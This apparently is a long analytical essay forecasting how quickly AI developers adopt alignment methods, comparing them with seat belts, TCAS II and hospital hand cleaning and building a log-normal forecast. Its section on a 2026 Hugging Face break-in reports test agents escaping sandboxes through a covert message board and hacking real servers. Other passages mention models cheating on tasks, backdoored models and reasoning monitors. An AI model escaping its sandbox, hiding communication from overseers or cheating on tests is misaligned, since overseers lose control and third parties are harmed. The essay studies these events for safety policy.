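The best evidence on whether adopters' own gain speeds adoption comes from hand cleaning. Hospital staff cleaned their hands about twice as often after touching a patient as before, and cleaning afterward also protected the staff themselves. Own gain probably matters more than its weak result in the table suggests.

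### What larger studies found

Rogers claims that the five attributes (relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability) explain 49% to 87% of the variance in how fast innovations spread. The range comes from separate studies, mostly of American commercial farmers. Legal Evolution (2017), a blog about innovation among lawyers, cites the range as a reason to use the attributes as a checklist before launching a product.

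Tornatzky and Klein (1982) pooled the results of 75 articles in a meta-analysis and found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent links to adoption. Vagnani and Volpe (2017) reached similar results in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, a much larger meta-analysis of 165 studies of organisations. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one attribute explains on its own.

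| Attribute | Correlation with adoption | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 0.39 | 15% |
| Compatibility | 0.36 | 13% |
| Complexity | −0.33 | 11% |
| Observability | 0.30 | 9% |
| Trialability | 0.11 | 1% |

Adding up the last column would overstate the total, because managers who see an innovation as advantageous usually also see it as compatible. A regression on the average correlations, which allows for this overlap, gives about 23% for all five together. That is less than half of Rogers's lower figure, but the two are not strictly comparable. Rogers's range concerns how fast innovations spread through a population, while Vagnani and Volpe's correlations concern whether an organisation adopts an innovation or intends to. The organisational results are the closer guide for AI developers, and they suggest giving little weight to how easily a company can try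 out an alignment method.

The British health department commissioned a review of how new practices spread through health services. In *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) found good evidence for all five attributes but judged them "necessary but not sufficient" for complex changes in organisations. People rarely consider an innovation that offers no relative advantage, but many innovations with a clear advantage still fail to spread. Greenhalgh and colleagues also identified other influences, including whether the innovation improves the user's own work and whether the user sees it as personally risky. An innovation is also more likely to spread when its risks and benefits match the distribution of power in the organisation. The Michigan checklist went against that distribution by letting nurses stop doctors, so the nurses needed the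 organisers' backing.

Greenhalgh and colleagues also warn that an innovation's attributes depend on who is adopting it and where. Seat belts were simple for carmakers to install, but many drivers found them clumsy. The evidence on organisations is also thinner than the number of studies suggests. According to *Beyond Adoption*, which looks back at the 2004 review, most of the research covered individuals adopting simple innovations over short periods.

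### Ratings made after the outcome

Many studies ask people to rate an innovation after they have adopted or rejected it. Someone who uses a tool every day has probably come to find it simple, and someone who turned it down has a reason to call it complicated. The decision may therefore shape the rating, which would produce the same correlation as the rating shaping the decision.

*Innovation Adoption Attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014) applied Tornatzky and Klein's method to studies from 1996 to mid-2011 that had used other attributes. About 90% of the studies of ease of use and 93% of the studies of cost had collected ratings after the adoption decision. More than three-quarters of the studies covered only one innovation. A study of one innovation can show why some people adopt it before others, but not why one innovation spreads faster than another. Tornatzky and Klein had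 recommended collecting ratings before the decision and comparing several innovations at once.

Measuring both the factors and adoption with one questionnaire can also inflate the correlations between them. Vagnani and Volpe found a correlation of 0.61 between managers' attitudes and adoption when researchers measured both in the same format, and 0.46 when the formats differed.

The scores for the twelve cases rely partly on hindsight. Rust gets a 1 for visible benefit because Google's engineers later found that Rust changes spent less time in review. A forecaster in 2021 could not have been sure of that. Changing the score to 0 would reduce the fast cases' average for visible benefit from 0.57 to 0.43.

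A forecaster can reduce this bias by having people who do not know how the case ended score it from documents that predate the outcome. For a new alignment method, the forecaster can follow a suggestion in Rogers's 1983 chapter and describe the method to potential adopters before they decide whether to use it. Engineers at AI companies could rate how well it fits their training process, and the forecaster could later compare those ratings with what the companies did.

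### Disasters, mandates and evidence

| Popular claim | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters drive adoption | Congress required TCAS II 16 months after Cerritos | The Grand Canyon collision killed more people, but no requirement followed for decades |
| Mandates drive adoption | Three-point belts went from 26% of new US cars in 1973 to 100% of 1974 models | The US Department of Defense required Ada for several years, then dropped the requirement |
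| Evidence drives adoption | Most HIV patients in the hardest-hit parts of Africa got rapid treatment within three years of the first studies | Staff in industrialised countries clean their hands on about 40% of occasions |

Disasters have a mixed record of prompting regulation, though histories of regulation give them a lot of the credit. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists twelve events or types of event that raised alarm about a technology. The clearest example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which led to a law the next year that phased in double hulls for tankers. Other examples are much weaker. American regulators were already tightening nuclear safety before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory has led to no significant policy change.

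Several of the events led governments to restrict a technology instead of making it safer. Italy closed its nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries soon after mad cow disease, though the disease had little to do with such food. An AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban or moratorium without speeding up the use of any particular alignment method.

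Mandates work best when a regulator can check compliance at a few points, such as car factories, and are weaker when many people have to cooperate every day. Legal Evolution summarises Rogers's view that decisions by a single authority are generally the fastest, but that people may get around them. Greenhalgh and colleagues found moderate evidence that compulsion gets more individuals to start using an innovation but may make it less likely to become routine. Some drivers disconnected the ignition interlock, an extreme example of this.

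The arrival of convincing evidence is often a poor guide to when adoption begins. In six of the twelve cases, the first serious adopter moved before such evidence existed. Evidence has more influence when adopters already want a solution and can easily act on it, as with HIV drugs that clinics already stocked.

### Famous cases and tangled causes

People remember these cases because each makes a good story, usually about a brilliant idea that others resisted or a disaster that forced a change. Safety devices that spread at an ordinary pace rarely get written about, so a forecaster who relies on famous cases will see too many unusually fast or slow adoptions. Famous cases also leave out measures that never spread, as do most fitted adoption curves.

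Choosing cases to illustrate a theory also creates bias. Gawande paired ether with antisepsis to show that innovations with visible benefits spread faster, so the pair cannot independently test that idea. Without those two, visible benefit still separates the fast cases from the slow ones, but the probability of getting such a clean split by chance rises from 2.7% to 7%.

The cases also overlap. Hand cleaning in hospitals became routine partly because of antisepsis, the two checklists share some steps, and TCAS II and crew resource management spread through the same airlines. The twelve rows therefore contain less information than twelve unrelated cases would.

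Several causes usually acted at once. TCAS II had a disaster, a tested product and a law within 16 months, so we cannot tell from its history how much each contributed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also notes that opponents of nuclear power and of trials that deliberately infect volunteers often cite past scandals and accidents. Those events may have changed public opinion, or campaigners may cite them because they are memorable, even if their opposition has other causes.

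The cases are more useful for identifying which features of a method to ask about than for deciding how much weight to give each one.

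## How far AI developers resemble earlier adopters

Frontier developers can change a safety practice faster than carmakers, airlines or hospitals could, but it is harder for outsiders to find out whether they have. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI took a month to extend a monitoring method to all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools, while airlines had six years to install TCAS II after Congress required it. That summer Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard it had introduced in May 2025 had not covered one large category of conversations for eleven months.

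### Reasons to expect shorter lags

TCAS II involved 149 airlines, and seat belts needed millions of drivers to cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If those four companies adopted an alignment method, it would reach most people who use American AI models.

AI developers also replace their main models within months, so a method that misses one release can go into the next. A large jet, by comparison, had an overhaul long enough to install TCAS II only about once every four years. Most people use the models through the developer's own servers, where engineers can add a monitor directly, while a car or an aircraft has to be brought in to be fitted with new equipment.

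Much of medicine's 17-year lag is the time journals, databases and textbooks take to carry a result from researchers to doctors. At an AI company, the researcher and the user may be on the same team, but this helps only with methods invented in-house. Alignment pretraining came from Geodesic Research, a research group working with people at Cambridge, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, so someone at a frontier developer still has to notice it, believe it and repeat it on a larger model. A small-scale repeat would take little compute, since each training run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, or less than a day on 1,000 chips.

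Claude also writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### Reasons to expect longer lags

Airlines competed too, but the law required all of them to install TCAS II at the same time. An AI company that delays a release for safety work has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the Challenger explosion, the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. NASA's engineers had recorded erosion in the shuttle's seals for years, and each safe flight made the next approval easier. Eventually the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think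 commercial pressure is shifting the burden of proof in the same way at AI companies. They acknowledge that, because they chose cases that ended in disaster, they can show how this happens but not how often.

Researchers could judge seat belts by counting deaths, but there is no accepted test of whether an alignment method works. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. Safety cases might eventually fill the gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that the versions proposed for frontier AI fall short of practice in older industries, where engineers develop the safety argument from the first design until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly begin once the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. Without an accepted test, companies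 can dismiss a good method as unproven, and those that adopt it cannot easily show what they gained.

Secrecy makes it harder for AI companies to copy one another's alignment methods, and imitation normally produces the steep part of an S-shaped adoption curve. Any carmaker could buy a Volvo and take the seat belt apart, but AI companies do not show rivals their training data or internal monitors. The benefits of alignment methods are also hard to see, as with most preventive measures.

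The risk keeps changing as well. A pulse oximeter from 1990 would still measure blood oxygen correctly, whereas a monitor that works on this year's AI model may fail on the next one. Companies therefore have to adopt some methods again with every generation of models.

Finally, the FAA could ground an airliner that lacked TCAS II. Congress had given no agency that kind of power over AI models by late October 2026, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was still discussing a leaked draft bill from Anthropic (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

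The reasons for speed mostly affect how fast a company can act once it has decided to adopt a method, while the reasons for delay affect whether it makes that decision.

### Five methods with dates

Each lag in the table runs from the first public evidence that a method works to its first known use in a developer's main products or its own operations. The dates for written principles and reasoning monitors make the companies look quicker to adopt than they were, because they invented these methods themselves and had probably worked on them for some time before publishing.

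| Method | First evidence | First serious use | Lag | Gain besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 2017 for games and simulated robots, 2020 for text | January 2022 | 4½ years, or 16 months from the work on text | Answers that customers preferred |
| Written principles | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | Fewer human raters, less evasive answers |
| Monitoring of reasoning | March 2025 | By July 2026 | Up to 16 months | Engineers catch models that cheat in training |
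| Classifiers on internal activity | April 2024 | By August 2026 | Up to 28 months | A cheap first filter for other monitors |
| Debate | 2018 | Little sign of any | Over 8 years, unfinished | None yet |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught software to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI used the method to improve summaries in 2020, and in January 2022, 4½ years after the paper, it made InstructGPT the default for outside developers. Most of that delay was a wait for language models worth training this way. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta had also released assistants trained on human ratings.

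Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human raters with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and an AI then judges which answers are less harmful. Anthropic used the method for its first Claude models in March 2023. Two years after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published a related method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules.

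OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model that read another model's chain of thought was much better at detecting cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the other model's actions. By July 2026 the company was monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way.

The classifiers that read a model's internal activity came out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In April 2024 Anthropic showed that very simple classifiers of this kind could tell when a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour was about to show it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such classifiers are now the first stage of the company's monitoring. They check every word or part of a word that a model writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.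 In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's turn towards safety tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

Debate had good early results too. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, because spotting a flaw in an argument should be easier than finding the answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could see a text that the human judges could not. Judges who read the debates answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without them. But a company that trains by debate needs more computing power, and no customer would notice the difference.

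The two methods that spread fastest between companies or into products also improved the product. Monitoring a model's reasoning helps engineers directly, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse model. This matches the earlier cases, where technologies with benefits that users could see tended to spread faster. But five well-known methods are weak evidence, and I would put little weight on the exact lags, which depend on the starting date chosen.

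### The break-in at Hugging Face

The history of TCAS II suggests that a disaster speeds up adoption most when a tested device is already available. The July 2026 break-in is a chance to check whether that pattern holds for an AI company.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and that the agents rarely gave up. They turned a service for installing software into a secret message board and used it to reach the internet. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. From July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while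 looking for solutions. An OpenAI security alert exposed them on July 19.

OpenAI's reasoning monitors were already tested and running on other work, but the company did not use them on these tests because it had reserved them for what it considered its riskiest work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time would probably have done less well, since OpenAI used its investigation to make the current ones better at spotting this behaviour.

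| Safeguard | What OpenAI reported by the end of August |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning | Required for all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; for the stronger Astra, required whenever it uses tools |
| Power to stop work | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm |
| Training pause | Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest planned run still on hold |
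| Stronger sandboxes | Required, but not yet in place for all work |
| Training agents to stop safely and distrust strangers' instructions | Under way |
| New company safety framework | Planned |
| Automatic shutdown | A long-term goal |

OpenAI announced the monitoring requirement on August 18, 30 days after the alert. After Cerritos, the FAA decided within weeks to act, but the law took 16 months and the equipment seven years. The same pattern appears in the table, where the safeguards that already existed came into force first and the untested ones are still plans.

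OpenAI cites both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking as reasons for the new monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing it covers, and that OpenAI will not pass the expense on to customers. A company in a race thus accepted a substantial alignment tax within a month, at least while the incident was in the news. OpenAI officials also acknowledged to Reuters (Seetharaman) that there are open questions about how well the monitoring works.

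Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth case, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

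In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By early September it had disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It also moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and added a test that gives a model a broken hacking task with no legitimate solution.

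Industry-wide standards moved more slowly. METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, The Decoder reported. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. None of this binds companies the way the 1987 law bound airlines. OpenAI wrote its monitoring rule in a month and could drop it as quickly. The evidence also comes from two companies that had their own incidents, so it is a weak guide to how developers respond to incidents at other companies.

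### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, which numbered about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap became public only because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026, so anyone recording adoption dates in 2025 would have used May. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses from the same document, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

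Outside reviewers can now see some material that developers leave out of their published risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

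This can bias the public record in a predictable direction, which is a serious problem for forecasters. In the São Paulo hospital, observers overestimated hand cleaning because staff knew they were being watched. In AI, the developer also chooses much of what outsiders see.

Access improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to trust METR much as passengers trust an FAA inspector, but METR needs Anthropic's permission for its access, while the inspector can visit an airline without asking.

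The best available source for resolving a forecast question is therefore an evaluator with this kind of access who answers a narrow question such as "Does the monitor run on every internal agent?" A company's own announcement would not be enough to confirm the answer.

### Whether AI labour removes the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They describe about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test in every situation they might face. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.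 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having suspected an infection.

Their evidence concerns organisations deciding whether to use AI, so it transfers only partly to companies deciding whether to make AI safer. Worry about safety leads a hospital to delay a new tool, but it gives an AI company a reason to adopt an alignment method sooner. Their other point, that organisations change more slowly than software, applies more directly. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand what the board meant. The agents rebuilt it within days of losing it.

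The best evidence for the opposite view is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), which Anthropic summarises on its website. Claude agents worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. They read the literature, proposed fixes, trained the models and tested them. Fixes that damaged a model's general abilities were rejected. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the failure.

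On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The best human proposal scored much closer to the agents.

In a second experiment, more relevant to adoption, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. When OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on human ratings, the whole process took about nine months.

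However, the agents had benchmarks to aim at, and there may be none for the most worrying failures. The study did not test whether the fixes still work after extensive further training. A monitor caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. So AI labour greatly speeds up building a fix but helps less in establishing whether it works.

The effect on the lag depends on how much of it is engineering:

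L = E/a + P + D

- E is the time needed to build the method and fit it into training.
- a is how many times faster AI makes that work.
- P is the time needed to gather convincing evidence on a frontier model.
- D is the time needed to decide and to extend the method to everything it should cover.

If engineering (E) takes 8 months, P takes 10 and D takes 6, all invented figures, the lag is 24 months. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the lag falls by 30% to 16.8 months. Even instant engineering would leave 16 months. AI can also shorten P by running more experiments, but only if people agree on what the experiments should measure.

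The AI labour that speeds up adoption of a safety method also speeds up development of the models the method is meant to make safe. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI shortens the adoption lag by 30% and the time until a dangerous capability emerges by 50%, a method that would have been adopted in time may be adopted too late.

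## Working out a forecast for one alignment method

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a university group publishes a new training method that makes language models less likely to report that they have finished a task when they skipped part of it. In the group's tests, the method reduces these false reports from 20% of tasks to 10% and lowers scores on general ability tests by one percentage point. It adds a step to fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, so a company could use it without rebuilding anything. The method is invented and the probabilities in the forecast are illustrative, but they are based on real past cases.

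### A question that someone can check

The forecast needs an event that two strangers would judge the same way:

*By March 1, 2030, will at least three of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a statement that they used this method, or a variant that keeps its central step, in training the most capable model they offer to the general public?*

Because of the words "to the general public", a method used only in Claude Mythos Preview would not count. That model, covered in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), was the company's most capable in April 2026 but was open only to selected customers.

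The clause about variants settles in advance what counts as adoption. For example, Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that training on AI-written documents resembling ordinary pretraining text improved alignment, even after later reinforcement learning. This method is close to alignment pretraining, and people could reasonably disagree about whether using it counts as adoption.

Requiring a published statement as evidence of adoption makes the forecast question checkable but misses cases where a company uses the method secretly. Anthropic's report leaves out some passages to protect intellectual property, so a company could use a method for years without outsiders knowing.

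### Four stages

A single lag combines several decisions. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary faced this problem in *Global Diffusion of Technological Innovations*, a marketing study of digital telephone switches in more than 160 countries. They modelled a country's first use of the switches separately from its full adoption of them. The table makes a similar separation for the invented method.

| Stage | Chance, if the stage before it happens | Median time for the stage | Chance it ever happens | Chance by 12 months | Chance by 36 months |
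|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer replicates the result on a large model | 85% | 4 months | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| One of the five uses it in its main model | 85% | 6 months | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| Three of the five use it | 83% | 8 months | 60% | 19% | 47% |
| All three still use it a year later, through rushed releases | 70% | 12 months (fixed) | 42% | 0% | 27% |

The question is about the third row, where the 60% is the product of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.83. That leaves a 40% chance that fewer than three developers ever adopt the method.

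The closest precedent is inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad behaviour, such as code that cheats on its tests. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each such example that asks for the bad behaviour. The model ties the behaviour to the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reported that it worked in four settings without much loss of the abilities they wanted the model to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from the other group, found that the instruction has to describe the behaviour, because an irrelevant phrase in its place was not effective.

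Anthropic's April 2026 report lists the method as a backup safeguard for Mythos Preview. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) says the company had already used it in some high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6, so the lag from publication to first use in a main model was less than six months. An outside group should expect a longer lag, because Anthropic employees helped write one of the two papers. The forum post *Inoculation prompting* says the groups also coordinated the name and the release.

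Replication results were mixed. Africa and Holmes cite a later study in which the method gave only partial protection against cheating during reinforcement learning. They also found that anyone who types the original instruction can bring the bad behaviour back, which produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time in their tests. Replacing the English instruction with a token that users cannot type cut this to 8% or less, but the new version failed against flattery and harassment. By November 2026, 13 months after publication, they named only Anthropic's models as examples of use in production, so a forecast question that required adoption by three of five developers would still have been open.

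Developers can copy a method quickly when it produces a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Safety practices have spread less evenly. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish a policy on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, or 60% of those promised. This matches the table's 60% only loosely, because some of the other eight companies may still publish, and writing a policy is easier than changing how a model is trained.

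The median total equals the sum of the stage medians (4, 6 and 8 months, or 18 in all) only if a method that is slow at one stage is equally slow at the others. If the stages were independent, the median total would be about 22 months and the range would be narrower. The actual figures are probably in between, since a company short of staff will be slow throughout but its rivals may not be.

### The reference class

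The forecast starts from alignment methods that AI developers have already used, because adopting them involved the same kind of decision as the one being forecast. A few people choose, no law applies, and the method goes into work the company already does. In five such cases, including inoculation prompting, the lag to first serious use ranged from 3 months to at most 28, with the lag for human feedback measured from the work on text. Debate, another alignment method, has not yet reached serious use.

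These lags are too short for the hypothetical method because most of the companies were using their own inventions, and because the lags measure adoption by one developer rather than three. Training on human feedback took up to 39 months to reach a third developer. Companies now release models much more often, so a median of 18 months for three developers is defensible but somewhat optimistic. An 80% interval of 6 to 54 months allows for a large error in either direction.

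Mansfield's large industrial firms are a useful outside check because, like AI developers, they were few and made decisions centrally. An innovation took an average of 7.8 years to reach half of them, well beyond the interval. Drivers and hospital staff belong in a different class because they had to repeat the safe behaviour every day.

### Years or replacement cycles

Some of the delay in past cases came from waiting for old equipment to wear out. A forecaster can remove this by dividing each lag by the length of one replacement cycle.

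The AI release cycle is short and hard to estimate. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 24 flagship releases by seven developers in 2025, or one per developer every three and a half months, and 23 in the first half of 2026, or one every two months. The rate varies by developer. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 13 major releases by Anthropic between early 2023 and mid-2026, or one every three months, and 7 by Meta, or one every six. Since the question needs three developers, the table below uses a four-month cycle.

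| Past case | Lag | One cycle | Lag in cycles | Same number of cycles for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, from launch to 95% of registered US cars | 39 years | 22 years | 1.8 | 7 months |
| TCAS II, from the law to the final deadline | 6 years | 4 years | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Rust, from version 1.0 to about half of new low-level Android code | 9 years | 1 year | 9 | 36 months |
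| Human feedback, from the work on text to InstructGPT | 16 months | 33 months | 0.5 | 2 months |

Americans scrap 4.5% of their vehicles each year, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Average Vehicle Age Rises to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), which gives the 22-year cycle for cars. Using the average age of 12.8 years instead would give three cycles, or 12 months. For TCAS II, the cycle is the time between overhauls long enough to install it, and for human feedback it is the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

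The two ways of counting give very different forecasts. If the invented method followed TCAS II in calendar time, its median lag would be 72 months and the chance of adoption within three years about 13%. In cycles the median would be 6 months and the chance 59%. (Both figures use the formula in the next part and keep the 40% chance of no adoption.)

Neither count is right alone, because a shorter replacement cycle reduces only the time spent waiting for replacements. If half of the six years for TCAS II went on waiting for overhauls and half on rules, testing and argument, the first half shrinks from three years to three months and the second stays at three years. The total is 39 months, nearly all of it spent on rules, testing and argument.

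Users replace AI models much faster than drivers replace cars. If 4.5% of cars are scrapped each year, half of today's cars will still be on the road in about 15 years. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks among customers of Vercel, a cloud company for web developers. Those customers can switch unusually easily, but even with a half-life of a year, old models would be a minor cause of delay.

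Release cycles can also get longer. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a lull in frontier releases in August 2026 and a White House plan to vet models before wide release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next month, but if vetting slowed later releases, any forecast expressed in cycles would cover more calendar time.

### The log-normal lag with a chance of no adoption

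The chance that the event has happened by month t is:

P(t) = (1 − q) × Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

- q is the chance that three developers never adopt the method. (It has nothing to do with the q in the Bass model.)
- m is the median lag in months among methods that do get adopted.
- σ is the spread of the lags.
- Φ is the share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

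A lag is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits adoption because lags counted from publication are never negative here, and a few are very long. It also treats errors as ratios. With a median of 18 months, a lag under 6 months (a third of the median) is as likely as one over 54 months (three times the median).

1. Find the spread. In a bell curve, 80% of cases fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so σ = ln(54/18) / 1.28, or 0.857.
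2. Find the position of the date. For 12 months, ln(12/18) / 0.857 = −0.473.
3. Convert it to a share. Φ(−0.473) = 0.32, so 32% of eventual adoptions come within a year.
4. Allow for methods that are never adopted. With q = 0.4, the chance is 0.6 × 0.32, or 19%.

The same steps for 36 months give 79% of eventual adoptions and a 47% overall chance of adoption. That chance rises to 55% by 60 months and never passes 60%.

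Medical statisticians use the same structure, called a mixture cure model, for patients who may never relapse. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) notes that economists call it a split population model and reliability engineers call it a limited-failure population model. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) warns that nobody can observe directly whether a particular patient is cured. Similarly, if a method has no adopters in 2029, we won't be able to tell whether developers will adopt it later or never.

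### A method that only prevents harm, and one required by law

The invented method has some commercial value because customers notice when a model falsely says it has run a test. Suppose instead that it reduces only a rare kind of sabotage that no customer has seen, and that it needs a new training pipeline. Tice and colleagues expect that kind of complexity to make adoption less likely.

The missing commercial value should raise q from 0.4 to 0.7, because it makes companies more likely never to adopt the method. The new pipeline takes time to build, which should double the median to 36 months. The higher q alone would cut the chance of adoption within three years from 47% to 24%, and the longer median alone would cut it to 30%. Together they cut it to 15%.

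For the legal case, suppose a law already in force when the method appears requires its adoption within two years. The median is 24 months, and the interval is much narrower, at 16 to 36 months, because companies tend to finish near a deadline. The deadline could still slip, as it did for TCAS II and seat belt reminders. A q of 0.1 allows for repeal, as happened with the ignition interlock requirement.

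| Method | Median | 80% interval | q | By 12 months | By 24 | By 36 | By 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 18 months | 6–54 | 0.4 | 19% | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| Only prevents harm, new pipeline | 36 months | 12–108 | 0.7 | 3% | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Required by law | 24 months | 16–36 | 0.1 | 1% | 45% | 81% | 90% |

The 1% for the legal case is too low, because it leaves out companies that would have adopted the method anyway. If voluntary and compulsory adoption were independent, the chance of adoption would be 20% at 12 months and 90% at 36 months. They probably aren't independent, since some companies wait for a deadline they know is coming.

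Such a law is unlikely. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which METR discusses, deal with companies' safety policies and do not prescribe a training method. If the forecaster gives such a law a 10% chance of existing in time, the three-year forecast rises only from 47% to about 52%.

### Which input moves the answer most

| Input | Values tried | Chance by 12 months | Chance by 36 months |
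|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no adoption (q) | 0.2 and 0.7 | 25% and 10% | 63% and 24% |
| Median lag | 12 and 36 months | 30% and 6% | 54% and 30% |
| 80% interval | 9–36 and 3.6–90 months | 14% and 22% | 54% and 43% |

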